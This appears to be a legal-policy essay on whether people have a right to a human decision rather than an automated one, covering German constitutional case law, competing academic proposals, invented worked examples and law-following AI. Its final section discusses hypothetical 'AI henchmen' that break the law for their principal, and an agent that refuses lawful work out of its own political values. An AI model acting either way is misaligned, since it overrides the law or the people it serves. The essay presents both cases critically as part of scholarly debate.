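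A German citizen cannot go to the Federal Constitutional Court merely because the country is becoming less democratic, since individuals cannot enforce the principle of democracy there. They can, however, enforce their right to vote, as the Court explained in its press release on the Lisbon judgment. The Court read a minimum of parliamentary power into that right, which let individuals enforce part of the democratic principle. The legal scholar Schönberger (2009) describes the result as an individual right to a sufficient link of legitimacy between voters and the European authorities that receive the powers.

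The Basic Law also protects this minimum from majorities. Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects certain principles, including democracy and human dignity, even if two thirds of both chambers vote for it. The Bundestag approved the Lisbon Treaty by 515 votes to 58, but Peter Gauweiler, one of its members, could still bring a constitutional complaint as a voter, because his colleagues could not waive his right by consenting to the treaty.

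An individual right came to protect a collective good because no court can restore one voter's share of parliament's power separately. If Gauweiler wins, the Bundestag keeps its powers for everyone, including voters who would have given them up. By contrast, when a borrower consents to an automated loan decision, that waiver takes effect whatever other borrowers do. Under the German rule, one objector can bring a transfer of power before a court even if millions of others acquiesce.

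The Court said that Germany could still give up its existence as a sovereign state, but only if the German people, rather than their elected representatives, decided this directly by adopting a new constitution. The judges left open whether even the people could abandon the core principles that Article 79(3) protects.

### Judges who protect parliament from itself

Wohlfahrt (2009) identifies three questions in the Lisbon judgment: whether the EU was democratic enough, whether Germany was giving up its sovereignty, and whether the tasks left to the Bundestag were important enough. On the last question, the Court named areas in which a national parliament must keep substantial room to decide, including criminal law, the use of force, taxes and spending, social policy and education. The Court upheld the treaty.

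The complainants still won in part, because the Court found that parliament's companion law on its own role in EU affairs gave the two chambers too little say. Some clauses of the treaty let EU institutions extend their powers or change voting rules without a new treaty, and the Court required the German government to get parliament's approval before agreeing to such changes. Germany could not ratify the treaty until parliament had passed a law that corrected these faults.

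Niedobitek (2009) objects that the Court's judgment restricted the political institutions' freedom to arrange their relationship with each other. Parliament and government had agreed on how to share the work, and judges whom voters cannot remove required them to change that arrangement. *Karlsruhe's Europe* (Auel and Baquero Cruz 2010), a study by the research institute Notre Europe, starts from the judgment's mixed reception.

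A defender of the Court can reply that it left policy alone and protected parliament's ability to decide, whereas judges who strike down a tax law stop parliament from doing what it wants. Members can also give power away for bad reasons, such as wanting a distant institution to take the blame for an unpopular choice. Future voters need someone to object for them, and the current majority may not do it.

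This answers only part of the objection. The Basic Law contains no list of tasks that parliament must keep, so the judges had to write one. They found in 1993 that monetary policy could go to a European central bank, and in 2009 that the main decisions on taxes and spending had to stay with parliament. There are reasons for that line, but another court could have drawn it elsewhere. Because it rests on Article 79(3), parliament cannot move it even by amending the constitution. If someone used the complaint against AI, judges would have to decide which parts of a budget or a benefits policy a ministry may leave to software. They would have fewer precedents than they had for treaties, and the technology might change before they ruled.

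### The official who keeps the power and never uses it

Suppose a city official awards contracts using an AI system that ranks the bids, and she always signs the award for the company ranked first. The law gives her the decision and allows her to choose another bidder, but she has never done so in four years and 600 contracts. Suppose also that automation bias has led her to stop considering the alternatives.

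Under the Albanian ruling, she still holds the power and answers for its use, so no tool has legally created, extended or transferred any power. A court could read "replace" more broadly and hold that software replaces a power when the official has stopped exercising judgment. The requirement of human oversight supports that reading. But the Court did not adopt it, and its emphasis on legal responsibility makes her signature more important.

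On a literal reading, the French conditions for relying solely on an algorithm would not apply to a decision she signed. The SCHUFA judgment of 2023 may have narrowed this gap for decisions about individuals, because the EU's highest court considered how strongly a bank relied on a score. If French judges applied that test to an official who always follows a ranking, they could treat the ranking as the decision and apply the 2018 conditions to it. They would have no reason to do so for contracts with companies, or for a ministry that follows its software when planning a budget.

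Germany's rule looks better suited to this problem because it concerns what parliament can still do. In a 2011 case about financial aid to Greece, the Court said that voters can complain if a hollowing out of the Bundestag's powers makes it legally or practically impossible for parliament to represent their will. A lawyer could use the word "practically" to argue that this can happen even when parliament keeps its formal powers. The Court's standard is close to what General Comment 25 requires of representatives, but it comes from a binding judgment.

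But the German cases were about treaties, laws and financial commitments that moved powers or limited parliament's choices. A finance ministry that buys forecasting software takes no power from the Bundestag, whose members can still reject the forecast. Even if members came to depend on such software, there might be no single act to challenge. A voter would have to persuade the Court to review a condition that had built up over years, or to order parliament to keep enough expertise of its own. Such an order would make the objection about judicial power much stronger, since the judges would be telling parliament whom to employ.

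The filing deadline is also an obstacle for the voter. A constitutional complaint against a German statute must normally reach the Court within a year after the statute takes effect. A law that lets ministries use AI for drafting and forecasting would look harmless during that year, because the ministries would still have the staff to do the work themselves.

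## The proposed universal right to a human decision and its critics

German voters can defend their parliament's powers because of how one court interprets one article of the Basic Law. Yuval Shany wants a protection that does not depend on where a person lives. In 2023, he argued that a right to a human decision was well on its way to becoming an international human right. Shany distinguishes human rights from ordinary legal rights in three ways. Human rights belong to every human being (universality). Nobody can lose them permanently, although states may restrict them for good reasons (inalienability). States also have duties under them, including a duty to protect people from companies.

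### The laws behind the claim

Some of Shany's evidence comes from outside Europe. China's Personal Information Protection Law lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects their rights and interests, and reject the decision if software alone made it. Several US states' consumer data laws include a similar right. The African Union's data protection treaty, the Malabo Convention, is stricter. Under it, a person "shall not be subject to" a decision with legal or substantial effects if it rests solely on automated evaluation of personal aspects. This wording is close to that of the EU's 1995 Directive. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the convention has no explicit exception for consent. Fifteen states had joined the convention by the end of 2023.

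Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's updated data protection treaty, bars significant decisions based solely on automated processing if nobody has considered the affected person's views. It needs 38 ratifications and had 31 in December 2023. Almost two years later it was still not in force, according to Shany (2025), in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights said people should be able to opt out of automated systems "where appropriate". It was never binding, and Shany describes it as abandoned. Italy, however, passed an AI law in 2025 that keeps responsibility for official and judicial decisions with people.

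This is a respectable list, but the laws on it do different things. The Malabo Convention forbids certain decisions, China's law lets people reject them, and Convention 108+ requires some kind of hearing without specifying that a human must conduct it. A lender could have a chatbot collect applicants' comments and feed them back into the software, then argue that it had complied. Shany acknowledged in 2023 that the content of the right was still unsettled and that lawmakers had seldom claimed broad international support for it.

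Shany (2023) explains in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* that his criteria mostly describe how people have justified new human rights in the past. They can show that the right to a human decision resembles other rights at a similar stage, which helps somewhat in predicting its future, but they do not show that states ought to adopt it.

By 2025 Shany had changed his position. He added a fourth mark of a human right, a high legal status, and found that most of the same laws fell short. The GDPR applies only where there is a connection to the EU, a person's consent can lift its protection, and it deals largely with companies. He calls the exceptions in Article 22 "too generous" for a full human right. His new position is more convincing than the claim that the right is already emerging, but it proposes the right rather than predicting it. The experts he consulted thought a global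 treaty unlikely, partly because the US government was hostile to AI regulation, and some preferred to let courts extend existing rights case by case. Shany therefore suggests starting with a non-binding text, as states did with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which preceded the binding covenants by 18 years.

Shany's version of the right would cover significant decisions about matters such as immigration status, welfare, jobs, credit and medical treatment, including automated recommendations that people routinely follow. An effective appeal to a human could be enough, so a person would not have to make every decision from the start. States could go on automating parking tickets. People who clearly prefer a decision by AI could usually choose it, but their consent would not justify relying on software alone in criminal cases or life-and-death medical decisions. This restriction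 resembles the public-interest limit on waiving rights in European human rights law.

### Who ranks above whom

Most of the reasons Shany gives for the right in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* (2024) concern bad decisions: bias, arbitrariness, opacity and a lack of anyone to hold responsible. In his argument from dignity, he instead observes that the power to decide someone's fate puts the decider above that person. Letting a machine decide may therefore suggest, at least to some people, that machines rank above humans.

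Shany extends this to situations that involve no decision. A patient may want a human nurse, or a pupil a human teacher, because software cannot feel empathy, compassion or friendship. He thinks a right to human-to-human interaction could develop from the right to a human decision and the right to know when one is dealing with AI. The right to know is of little use to a patient who learns that the nurse is a machine but cannot ask for a person instead.

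One weakness of the argument from hierarchy is that software has no rank. If a program refuses someone asylum, the ministry that chose the program has the same power over her as if an official had refused her. She might still reasonably be offended that nobody at the ministry thought her case worth an hour of their time. That complaint holds even if the refusal was correct, and it is stronger if richer or better-connected applicants have their cases decided by a person.

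The argument from empathy is more about the nature of the decision. Solove and Matsumi (2024) point out that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to weigh and may never be. Relying on what software can count also changes the decision. For example, a decision about a family might depend on how many times someone has reported it instead of on a caseworker's view of whether it is coping. However, an official with 60 files may not show much empathy either. Shany himself accepts that many people may prefer AI, and ties his argument to a "present transitional phase" in which dealing with humans still seems normal.

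### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the American legal scholar Huq (2020) examines the usual reasons for such a right and finds that none justifies it in general. He focuses on government agencies that use machine learning to make many similar decisions, such as those on welfare claims and bail. People are already involved in all these decisions, because they choose the data and design and train the model. So a right to a human decision must mean that a person steps in after the software has classified someone, and Huq asks why that timing should matter.

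Accuracy cannot justify a right to a human decision if the software makes fewer mistakes. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave in to pressure from residents and stopped using a very effective program for finding defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to dig found far fewer defective pipes.

The hardest case for Huq's argument is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that a right to review would also attract "Elizabeth Taylors," his name for people whom the software had correctly turned down. A reviewer cannot easily tell the two groups apart, and people with money and education are the most likely to appeal. If reviewers get enough cases wrong, review increases the total number of errors.

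Huq supports this with the history of American sentencing. After the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges grew, in some places almost doubling, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. He also cites studies in which probation officers made predictions worse by overriding a risk score. The sentencing evidence is less direct than it looks, because two judges can differ without either being wrong, as Huq partly concedes. The Colorado child protection trial suggests that people can do well when they know something the software doesn't, as Catherine Taylor did when she knew that the record was not hers.

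Huq would rather fix the background check for everyone than correct its results one person at a time. That is sensible, but the agency first has to learn that the check is faulty, and complaints are one way it does. Huq accepts that individual reviews may help with this.

He is equally doubtful that dignity justifies the right. Going before an official can be humiliating, since a powerful stranger examines your failings and may dislike you, whereas a machine does not show contempt. A hope for mercy cannot support a right either, because nobody is entitled to mercy. Without a better reason, Huq thinks, the wish for a human decision may be little more than "an aesthetic preference" that our children may not share.

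Huq instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Statisticians call a risk score well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the people it scores at 20% go on to reoffend. Huq uses the term more broadly to cover due process, privacy and discrimination as well, and people could enforce the right in court. He explains in *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, an essay for the magazine Psyche, that the right would entitle people to be judged by a sound system but not to a correct decision. Taylor would win if she showed that the background check was a bad system, but not if she showed only that it was wrong about her.

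### Lobel's right to demand the machine

Huq would let agencies automate, but the legal scholar Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, would sometimes require them to. She proposes a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, wherever it outperforms people, and she expects that the law will sometimes have to prohibit human intervention. In her view, lawmakers study the failures of AI without asking how often people fail at the same task. She wants them to compare AI and people on performance, reach, opacity, how easy failures are to trace, prospects for improvement, and liability.

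Her best example concerns criminal records. Some Americans are entitled to have old convictions cleared but must apply first, and because of that requirement, many such laws help few people. Software could clear the record of everyone who qualifies. This would give people something they are owed, and it is hard to see whose dignity would suffer.

Other examples support Lobel's argument less well. Aviation rules require autopilot when aircraft fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation. She describes this as keeping humans out of the loop, but the pilots are still in the cockpit and can take over. In child welfare, she cites a study of tools that assist caseworkers. The study supports giving caseworkers good tools but provides little evidence about removing them from decisions.

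Lobel also opposes a general right to know that AI made a decision, because disclosure can feed irrational distrust. In experiments, patients have accepted worse care to have a human decide. Her worry is fair, but secrecy would undermine her own proposal, because a patient who does not know whether a doctor or a program read her scan cannot tell whether her right to automation was respected.

### A photograph of a mole

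Suppose a public health service asks people to send in photographs of suspicious moles and uses software to decide who needs an urgent appointment. Of 10,000 people who respond, 100 have melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The software misses 10 of the melanomas and calls in 1,000 healthy people, while dermatologists would miss 15 and call in 1,500. These numbers are invented, though Lobel reports that AI already diagnoses some skin cancers more accurately than doctors do. Amina receives an automated message that she does not need an appointment, but she wants a dermatologist to look at her photograph.

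Shany would let a patient have a human decision, either instead of the software's or on appeal. He would also respect a patient's preference for the software, and he proposes a separate right of access to AI systems that are safe and reasonably available. But if deciding whether to look for melanoma counts as a life-and-death decision, software alone could not make it, even with the patient's consent.

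Huq's argument supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose 900 of the people the software turned away ask for a review, and the dermatologists find two more melanomas but also call in 90 healthy people. The number of mistakes rises from 1,010 to 1,098. Huq would have the service use the doctors' time to test the software instead, for instance to see whether it misses more melanomas on dark skin, and then correct it for everybody.

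The raw count is misleading because a missed cancer is much worse than a wasted appointment. Most people would probably accept 45 unnecessary appointments to find one melanoma. But those appointments are then unavailable to other patients, and the 900 people who asked may be the most confident patients rather than those most at risk.

Under Lobel's approach, patients could insist on the software, and a service that offered only dermatologists would be failing them. Lobel might also forbid dermatologists to cancel urgent appointments the software had made, if the evidence showed that such cancellations were usually wrong. Amina might still get a second look, but only if second looks improved the results.

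### What error rates cannot settle

In the melanoma example, a biopsy eventually shows which diagnosis was right. But in asylum cases, usually nobody learns what would have happened to the applicant in the country she fled, so an agency can compare its software only with the decisions of officials and judges. Software that matches those decisions perfectly will have copied their mistakes. Huq limits his argument to decisions with enough past data to make good predictions, and he accepts that software may be the wrong method for moral judgments. The accuracy argument for automation is therefore weak in some of the areas where the state has most power over a person.

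But suppose someone solves this problem and the software errs less often than officials. If the right to a human decision exists to prevent errors, there is then little reason to keep it for asylum, and less as the software improves. Most of Shany's reasons for the right are vulnerable to this objection. *A Right to a Better Decision*, a Regulatory Review commentary that sides with Huq, says the public may one day call for government by AI decision for the same reason it now wants humans to decide.

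A right that protects people's standing would not fade in this way. Few people defend trial by jury by claiming that jurors are the most accurate judges of fact available. Huq thinks the US Constitution would probably prevent a machine from deciding guilt, and accepts that this might reflect a widely shared moral intuition. Much of the dispute is about whether a state's authority depends on people taking part in its legal processes, which cannot be settled by measuring error rates. Huq does not find that view compelling, but he admits in a footnote that he may have no complete answer to it.

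Another argument appeals to shared power. In *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, the political theorist Bhorat argues that automated decisions move deliberation away from ordinary people, who learn to be citizens partly by practising it. Shany makes the related suggestion that the right to a human decision would extend democratic participation, which Article 25 of the ICCPR protects more directly.

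Both arguments must account for people who prefer a decision by software. The argument from standing is compatible with this preference, since a person can decline a hearing without being degraded. An asylum seeker who has reason to fear a hostile official may sensibly choose the software, and it would be rather insulting to force the official on her for the sake of her dignity. The argument from shared power is harder to reconcile with this preference, because if nearly everyone chooses the software, the ministry will dismiss its officials and they will lose their share of power.

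Anyone who defends the right as a way to protect collective self-government therefore has to say that the asylum seeker must accept a less accurate decision for the benefit of others. States do impose such burdens, such as jury service, but jurors are citizens who share in the power they help to preserve. The asylum seeker has no vote, and she may be deported if the official wrongly refuses her.

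A ministry could avoid most of this unfairness by letting the software grant asylum but requiring an official to make every refusal. Apart from the wait, no applicant would then be worse off than under the software alone. Officials would sometimes grant asylum to people who do not qualify, as Huq would warn, and the harm from those mistakes would fall mainly on the public whose power the rule protects.

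## Whether individual rights add up to collective control

A rule that only human officials may refuse asylum would protect each applicant and also keep officials in their jobs. Existing laws vary widely in how far they do both.

| Rule | Who holds the protection | Who can waive it | Must a human decide? | Does it bind private companies? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The data subject | The data subject, by explicit consent; making a contract can have the same effect | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes | Data subjects, regulators, and non-profit organisations acting for data subjects |
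| UK law, Articles 22A to 22D | The data subject | Most decisions need no waiver; explicit consent can lift the ban on using sensitive data | Usually only on request, after the decision | Yes | Data subjects and the regulator |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | People who work through apps | Nobody | Yes, to restrict, suspend or close an account | Yes, once it is in national law | Workers and national authorities |
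| AI Act, oversight of high-risk systems | No individual; providers and deployers have duties | Nobody | Generally no, but people must supervise | Yes | Regulators, to whom anyone can complain |
| ICCPR, Article 25 | Citizens | Voters may stay at home where the law allows it, but cannot waive ballot secrecy | Not expressly, but elected representatives must hold real power | No | Citizens of states that accept the complaints procedure, without a binding result |
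| German Basic Law, Article 38 | Voters | Nobody, including a two-thirds majority in parliament | Not expressly, but the Bundestag must keep enough power | No | Any voter, in the Federal Constitutional Court |

Only the Platform Work Directive requires a human decision, binds private companies and prevents people from signing the protection away. It covers only a few decisions, all in platform work.

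### How separate rights can protect everyone

One person with a good case can change a rule for everybody, so rights of this kind can have a collective effect even if only a few people insist on them. A bank hardly notices when a single customer leaves, but OQ's challenge after she was refused a loan led to a judgment that binds every credit agency in the EU. Millions of other borrowers had accepted their scores without complaint, but this did not weaken her case. The same was true of Gauweiler's challenge to the Lisbon Treaty.

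Rights also keep people employed. A lender that must offer human intervention needs employees who can assess a loan, and the AI Act will require it to have trained supervisors even if every borrower consents to automation. Their salaries reduce the savings from automating everything. These employees can also do more than the law requires, such as noticing that the software treats seasonal workers badly, warning a journalist or refusing an order.

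People can also exercise their rights together. The French Uber drivers complained through one organisation, and the resulting fine was far larger than the penalty that two drivers had won in court. Legislatures sometimes turn a successful case into a general rule. After the SCHUFA judgment, Germany banned the use of addresses and social media data in credit scores, which also protects people who do not know about Article 22.

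This argument is strong where the law forbids an institution from automating its decisions about identifiable people, and it weakens as the exceptions to that prohibition widen.

### What one person's waiver costs others

At a hypothetical bank, ten loan officers decide 20,000 applications a year at a total cost of €600,000, or €30 per application. The bank then offers an instant automated decision, and 18,000 applicants accept. Each saves a few days and does nothing wrong by accepting. But if the bank keeps all ten officers, each of the remaining 2,000 human decisions costs €300, so it will probably keep only one. That officer has no colleague to consult and sees too few ordinary cases to stay in practice, and applicants who want a person have to wait when she is ill.

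An applicant's choice between the software and a person also starts to reveal something about them. If most applicants with a steady salary choose the software, those who ask for a person will more often have irregular incomes or old debts, and the bank could treat the request itself as a warning sign. Someone who asks for a person because they value privacy or distrust computers would then be at a disadvantage because of other people's choices. Voters who kept their ballots secret would face the same problem if secrecy were optional.

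These losses can remain after the software is gone. Bogiatzis-Gibbons reports in *Beyond Individual Accountability* (2024) that after Kentucky withdrew an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud, social work there remained automated and less skilled. A right to a human decision gives little protection if the people who knew how to make that decision have left.

A waiver can also help others. If the bank kept its ten officers, the 2,000 applicants who wanted a person would each get far more of the officers' time. A public agency with a fixed staff might work this way, letting software approve easy claims so that caseworkers can concentrate on difficult ones. But the people who consent have no say in whether the agency keeps those caseworkers.

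Competition makes it harder for banks to keep human officers. A bank that employs ten officers for 2,000 applicants has higher costs than a rival that employs one. Article 22 protects the bank with ten officers only where the law forbids both banks to automate. Where consent makes automation lawful, the bank that persuades the most customers to consent saves the most money. Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warned that the Commission's proposed clause on contracts would create a similar incentive in recruitment, performance evaluation and dismissal.

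### A million invented decisions

Suppose institutions in a country make 1,000,000 decisions about people in a year, and an exception to the law lets software make 700,000 of them alone. Of the people affected by those 700,000 decisions, 3% (21,000) ask for a review, and 10% of the reviews (2,100) change the result. In the other 300,000 cases, a person decides after seeing the software's recommendation and departs from it 5% of the time, which changes 15,000 outcomes. Altogether, people change 17,100 outcomes, or about 1.7%.

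All these numbers are invented, but the calculation makes it possible to compare them. If *a* is the automated share of decisions, *r* the share of people who ask for a review, *c* the share of reviews that change the result, and *d* the share of human decisions that depart from the software, people change this share of all outcomes:

*a* × *r* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × *d*

Changing one number at a time gives these results:

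| Change to the example | Outcomes people change | Share of all decisions |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 17,100 | 1.71% |
| 6% ask for a review | 19,200 | 1.92% |
| 20% of reviews change the result | 19,200 | 1.92% |
| People depart from the software in 10% of their decisions | 32,100 | 3.21% |
| Software alone decides 500,000 cases | 26,500 | 2.65% |
| Software alone decides 900,000 cases | 7,700 | 0.77% |

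The number of automated decisions has the largest effect on how many outcomes people change. If it rises by a tenth, to 770,000, people change 19% fewer outcomes. If officials depart from the software a tenth less often, people change about 9% fewer. If either the number of requests for review or their success rate falls by a tenth, people change only about 1% fewer.

A case decided by a person has a 5% chance of ending differently from the software's recommendation, while an automated case has a 0.3% chance, because 3% of people ask for a review and 10% of reviews succeed. Half of the people affected would have to ask for a review to make up the difference. With 3% still asking, the chance would rise only to 3% even if every review succeeded. On these numbers, a campaign to tell people about their right to a review would achieve much less than a narrower exception for contracts.

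But 1.7% is a poor measure of human control. It counts a corrected mistake and a new mistake equally, and it would fall if the software improved and officials had fewer reasons to disagree with it. It also gives a parking permit the same weight as an asylum claim. And few people ask for a review of a decision in their favour. If the software approved 600,000 of its 700,000 cases, almost all of the 21,000 requests would come from the 100,000 people it refused. About a fifth of them would have objected, which looks much healthier than 3% of all cases.

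The calculation also leaves out the effect one review can have on other cases. A single complaint might reveal an error that the agency then corrects in 5,000 others. The calculation doesn't count the unlawful orders that nobody gives because officials would refuse them, either.

Most importantly, people also choose the software's rules. If a minister lowered the score at which the software stops a benefit, she might change 40,000 outcomes in a morning, more than twice as many as all the officials and reviewers change in a year. Whoever sets that score has more power than the people who review the cases. Article 22 lets claimants challenge the results in their own cases, but it doesn't give them a vote on the score.

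### Decisions about nobody in particular

A drug company might let an AI system choose which diseases to research. A pension fund might let one choose its investments, and a supermarket might let one set the same price for every shopper. Patients, workers and customers could all be affected, but none of these decisions has to be about an identifiable person, so nobody could invoke Article 22. Neither the AI Act's high-risk rules nor ICCPR Article 25 fills this gap. Article 25 does cover a ministry that uses AI to draft laws, but it is hard to enforce.

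These gaps matter because gradual disempowerment is largely about who directs research, investment and government. If software decided which industries received money, borrowers would have very little control over the economy, even if every one of them had a right to a human loan officer.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons points out that even when a decision concerns an individual, an appeal deals only with that decision, while the fault may lie in the combined effect of the system's decisions. For example, each of 10,000 refused loans might be defensible even if together they leave a neighbourhood without credit.

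Individual control over data has the same weakness. The legal scholar Viljoen argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that technology companies use data mainly to learn about populations rather than particular people. Since credit scores rely on comparisons with similar people, someone who refuses to share much data can still get a low score because of what a credit agency learned from people who agreed to share theirs.

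Other laws cover some of this. Competition authorities can investigate a supermarket's prices, trustees must answer for a pension fund's investments, and parliaments can amend a ministry's bill. Article 22 can reasonably leave that work to them. But these laws have other purposes, such as protecting competition or savings. A pension fund could earn good returns and satisfy its regulator even if nobody was left who could choose its investments without the software.

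### Rights that nobody can sell

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished three ways the law can protect something a person is entitled to. Under a property rule, anyone who wants it must pay the holder's price. Under a liability rule, someone may take it without the holder's agreement but must pay compensation set by a court or other public body. If the entitlement is inalienable, the holder cannot sell it.

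The consent exception in Article 22 resembles a property rule. A borrower agrees to give up a human decision in return for something else, usually a quick answer. The contract exception is closer to a liability rule, since the lender can automate the decision without separate consent but must offer a review afterwards.

Calabresi and Melamed explain when a ban on selling may be justified. If a landowner sells to a factory that will pollute the area, the neighbours lose. In theory they could pay the owner not to sell, but there are too many of them to organise, and each would prefer the others to pay. The state could tax the sale by the amount of the neighbours' loss, but if nobody would pay a tax that high, a ban is simpler.

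Borrowers who want their bank to keep its loan officers are in the same position as those neighbours. They cannot find the 18,000 customers who are about to tick the box, let alone pay them to wait for a person to decide. A government could charge lenders, say, €2 for every automated decision and use the money to train and employ human reviewers. But nobody knows how much each automated decision harms everyone else, and if the charge were too low, lenders would pay it and keep automating. A ban is easier to defend for decisions such as dismissals and benefit refusals, where losing human judgment could do serious harm.

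Even a right that nobody can sell is useless if officials approve every recommendation without reading it, so a ban also needs rules on those officials' training, review time and job security.

### Deciding together

Viljoen proposes governing data democratically, because individual rights cannot represent the interests of everyone whom the data affect. In *The Data Economy is Political*, a review of a draft of Viljoen's article, Waldman (2021) observes that most proposed privacy laws combine individual control with companies' internal compliance procedures, and he thinks both fall short. Under a rule based on effects on others, a use of data would be judged by what it does to a population, whether or not each person has agreed to it. Germany's ban on using addresses in credit scores is a modest example, since borrowers cannot waive it by consenting.

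Workers already sometimes make decisions collectively. In Germany, an employer generally needs its works council's agreement before it introduces technology that monitors employees' conduct or performance. The council can bargain over effects that individual consent forms don't cover. For example, it might accept scheduling software if the company keeps six human dispatchers. Social Europe argues that EU labour law depends on this kind of collective participation, whereas the Digital Omnibus would leave more responsibility to individual organisations.

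Collective consent is harder to arrange for borrowers or benefit claimants, who rarely know each other and have no council. It can also be unfair, because a majority with regular working hours might accept software that treats night workers badly. Some individual rights would therefore have to apply whatever the majority decides. A works council also has little reason to protect customers or people who live near the company.

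Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a "Right to AI" that would apply much more widely. Individuals and communities would help decide what AI systems are for, which data they use and which risks are acceptable. Mushkani and colleagues call this a power right, as distinct from rights to have a decision explained or to contest it. They suggest local AI councils, public audits and data that communities own and manage together. A local AI council could, for example, object to a benefits agency's risk score before the agency used it on anyone.

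The proposal borrows from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", which ranks forms of participation by how much power they give citizens. At the bottom, officials manipulate people into thinking they have a say. Consultation is higher but guarantees no influence, and at the top citizens are in control. Mushkani and colleagues adapt the ladder into four levels for AI. At the lowest, people are only consumers, who might fill in a survey. They warn that an institution can invite people to take part without giving them any power, which critics call "participation-washing". For example, a city council might collect 4,000 comments and then buy the system it had already chosen.

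Bogiatzis-Gibbons is more specific about institutions and describes a weaker and a stronger form of democratic control. The weaker form covers only the state. Governments would have to disclose their AI systems, use them under valid laws and accept supervision by an authority independent of the executive. The stronger form covers AI throughout society and includes the choice to keep it out of an area such as child protection. Citizens' assemblies could help make such choices. He accepts that public deliberation is expensive and that most algorithms are too unimportant to justify it.

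His weaker form is the easiest place to start, because some governments already keep public registers of their systems. Voters could use a register to see which systems to debate, though it would not keep anyone in charge. The stronger form comes closer to collective human control, but the assembly's choice would bind people who disagree with it, a difficulty that the consent exception avoids.

### The objection from individual freedom

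Maria, the borrower who ticked the box, may have had a good reason. If her boiler has broken in January, three days is a long wait. Her waiver alone does almost no harm, since the bank will not dismiss a loan officer because of one application. It seems wrong to make her go without heat so that other people can have a healthier democracy.

Labour law offers a partial reply. In many countries, a worker cannot agree to work for less than the minimum wage, even if she badly wants the job. One reason is that her agreement would make it harder for others to insist on more. But some differences between the two cases favour Maria. A worker who accepts lower pay puts fairly direct pressure on others, while an automated loan would contribute to a loss of self-government only through a long and uncertain chain of events. A compulsory wait would also be hardest on people without savings.

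Lawmakers can protect most of the shared interest and still let Maria choose an automated decision. They could require the lender to offer a human decision at no extra charge, with enough staff to answer within three days, however many customers choose the software. This places the burden on the company that profits from automation. The argument from freedom is weaker for dismissals and benefit claims, where people seldom have a real choice.

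The lender might object that its software is its own property. Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies to a similar argument, associated with the philosopher Robert Nozick, who wanted the state to do little more than protect people and their property. The reply is that AI systems often contain open-source code, depend on publicly funded research and result from the work of many people besides their owners, and that they sometimes use unjustly acquired data. This weakens an absolute claim to the software, but it would not justify every restriction on its use.

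### What a law-following AI would have to refuse

If software replaces many of the officials who could refuse an unlawful order, one possible remedy is to build software that also refuses such orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI agents that serve their principal, the person or organisation instructing them, only within the law. An agent here means a system that can do anything at a computer as well as a human expert. The paper contrasts law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law whenever doing so served the principal's interests.

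O'Keefe and colleagues' case for law-following AI agents is strongest in government, because the threat of prison can deter officials from breaking the law but cannot deter an AI agent. They would therefore require proof that an agent follows the law before a government could use it in a sensitive role. Such an agent should always refuse a mayor's order to stop benefits in districts that voted against him, and no one can promise that human officials would do the same.

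O'Keefe and colleagues do not insist that agents obey every law. They give priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law (the law on compensation for harm), and leave the full list open. If the list included the rules on automated decisions, an agent would have to refuse several things that an employer might ask of it:

- It could not reject a loan application by itself unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applied.
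- It could not enter approvals in the name of an official who had never looked at the cases.
- It could not close a driver's account without a human decision, once the Platform Work Directive was in national law.
- It could not base a decision on health data just because the applicant had ticked a general consent box.
- In a French public agency, it probably could not make a decision alone if nobody there could explain in detail how it had done so.

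Some of these duties would require the agent to study its human colleagues. Because of the SCHUFA judgment, an agent that scores loan applicants would need to know whether the loan officers ever depart from its scores. If they never did, it might have to stop scoring or tell the bank to change how its officers work. Few employees would welcome this scrutiny from a colleague, but it would be a better check than waiting for an applicant to sue.

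The law is also often unclear. The CJEU has not ruled on when automation is "necessary" for a contract under Article 22, so an agent would have to interpret the word on its own. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having agents predict how a court would decide, but point out that some legal questions are unlikely to reach a court. They also worry about concentrated power, because one judge's interpretation could change how every law-following agent behaves. If thousands of lenders used the same agent, its interpretation of "necessary" could matter more than any regulator's guidelines.

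O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report a concern that strict automated compliance would give force to rules that authorities rarely enforce, citing the GDPR as an example. Legislators may never have meant some of those rules to apply so rigidly. For Article 22, this might be an improvement, since a prohibition would take effect without a six-year investigation.

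The same agent could lawfully help a bank automate nearly everything. It could write a clear consent form with an unticked box, explain the software honestly and offer a human decision within three days. It could compare several lawful versions of the form and find the one most customers accept. In the invented country, forms like this might raise the number of automated decisions from 700,000 to 900,000. People would then change 7,700 outcomes instead of 17,100. The agent could also plan the loan officers' redundancies, provided the bank followed employment law, and draft a letter asking parliament for a wider exception.

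An agent that refused to work on lawful consent forms in order to protect democracy would be making a political decision that nobody elected it or its developer to make. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that many immoral acts are legal, often rightly, and they do not rule out moral reasoning by AI. But they note that it is controversial for an AI system to override a user's lawful request because of values its developer chose, and they consider laws passed by elected representatives a more legitimate constraint. The agent could reasonably tell the bank how many jobs and human decisions the form would remove, and leave the choice to people.

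Law-following AI would be only as protective as the law, and the law can change. If new British regulations declared that a ten-second check counted as meaningful human involvement, some caseworkers would probably keep reading the files, but a law-following agent could switch every agency that used it to ten-second checks on the day the regulations took effect.
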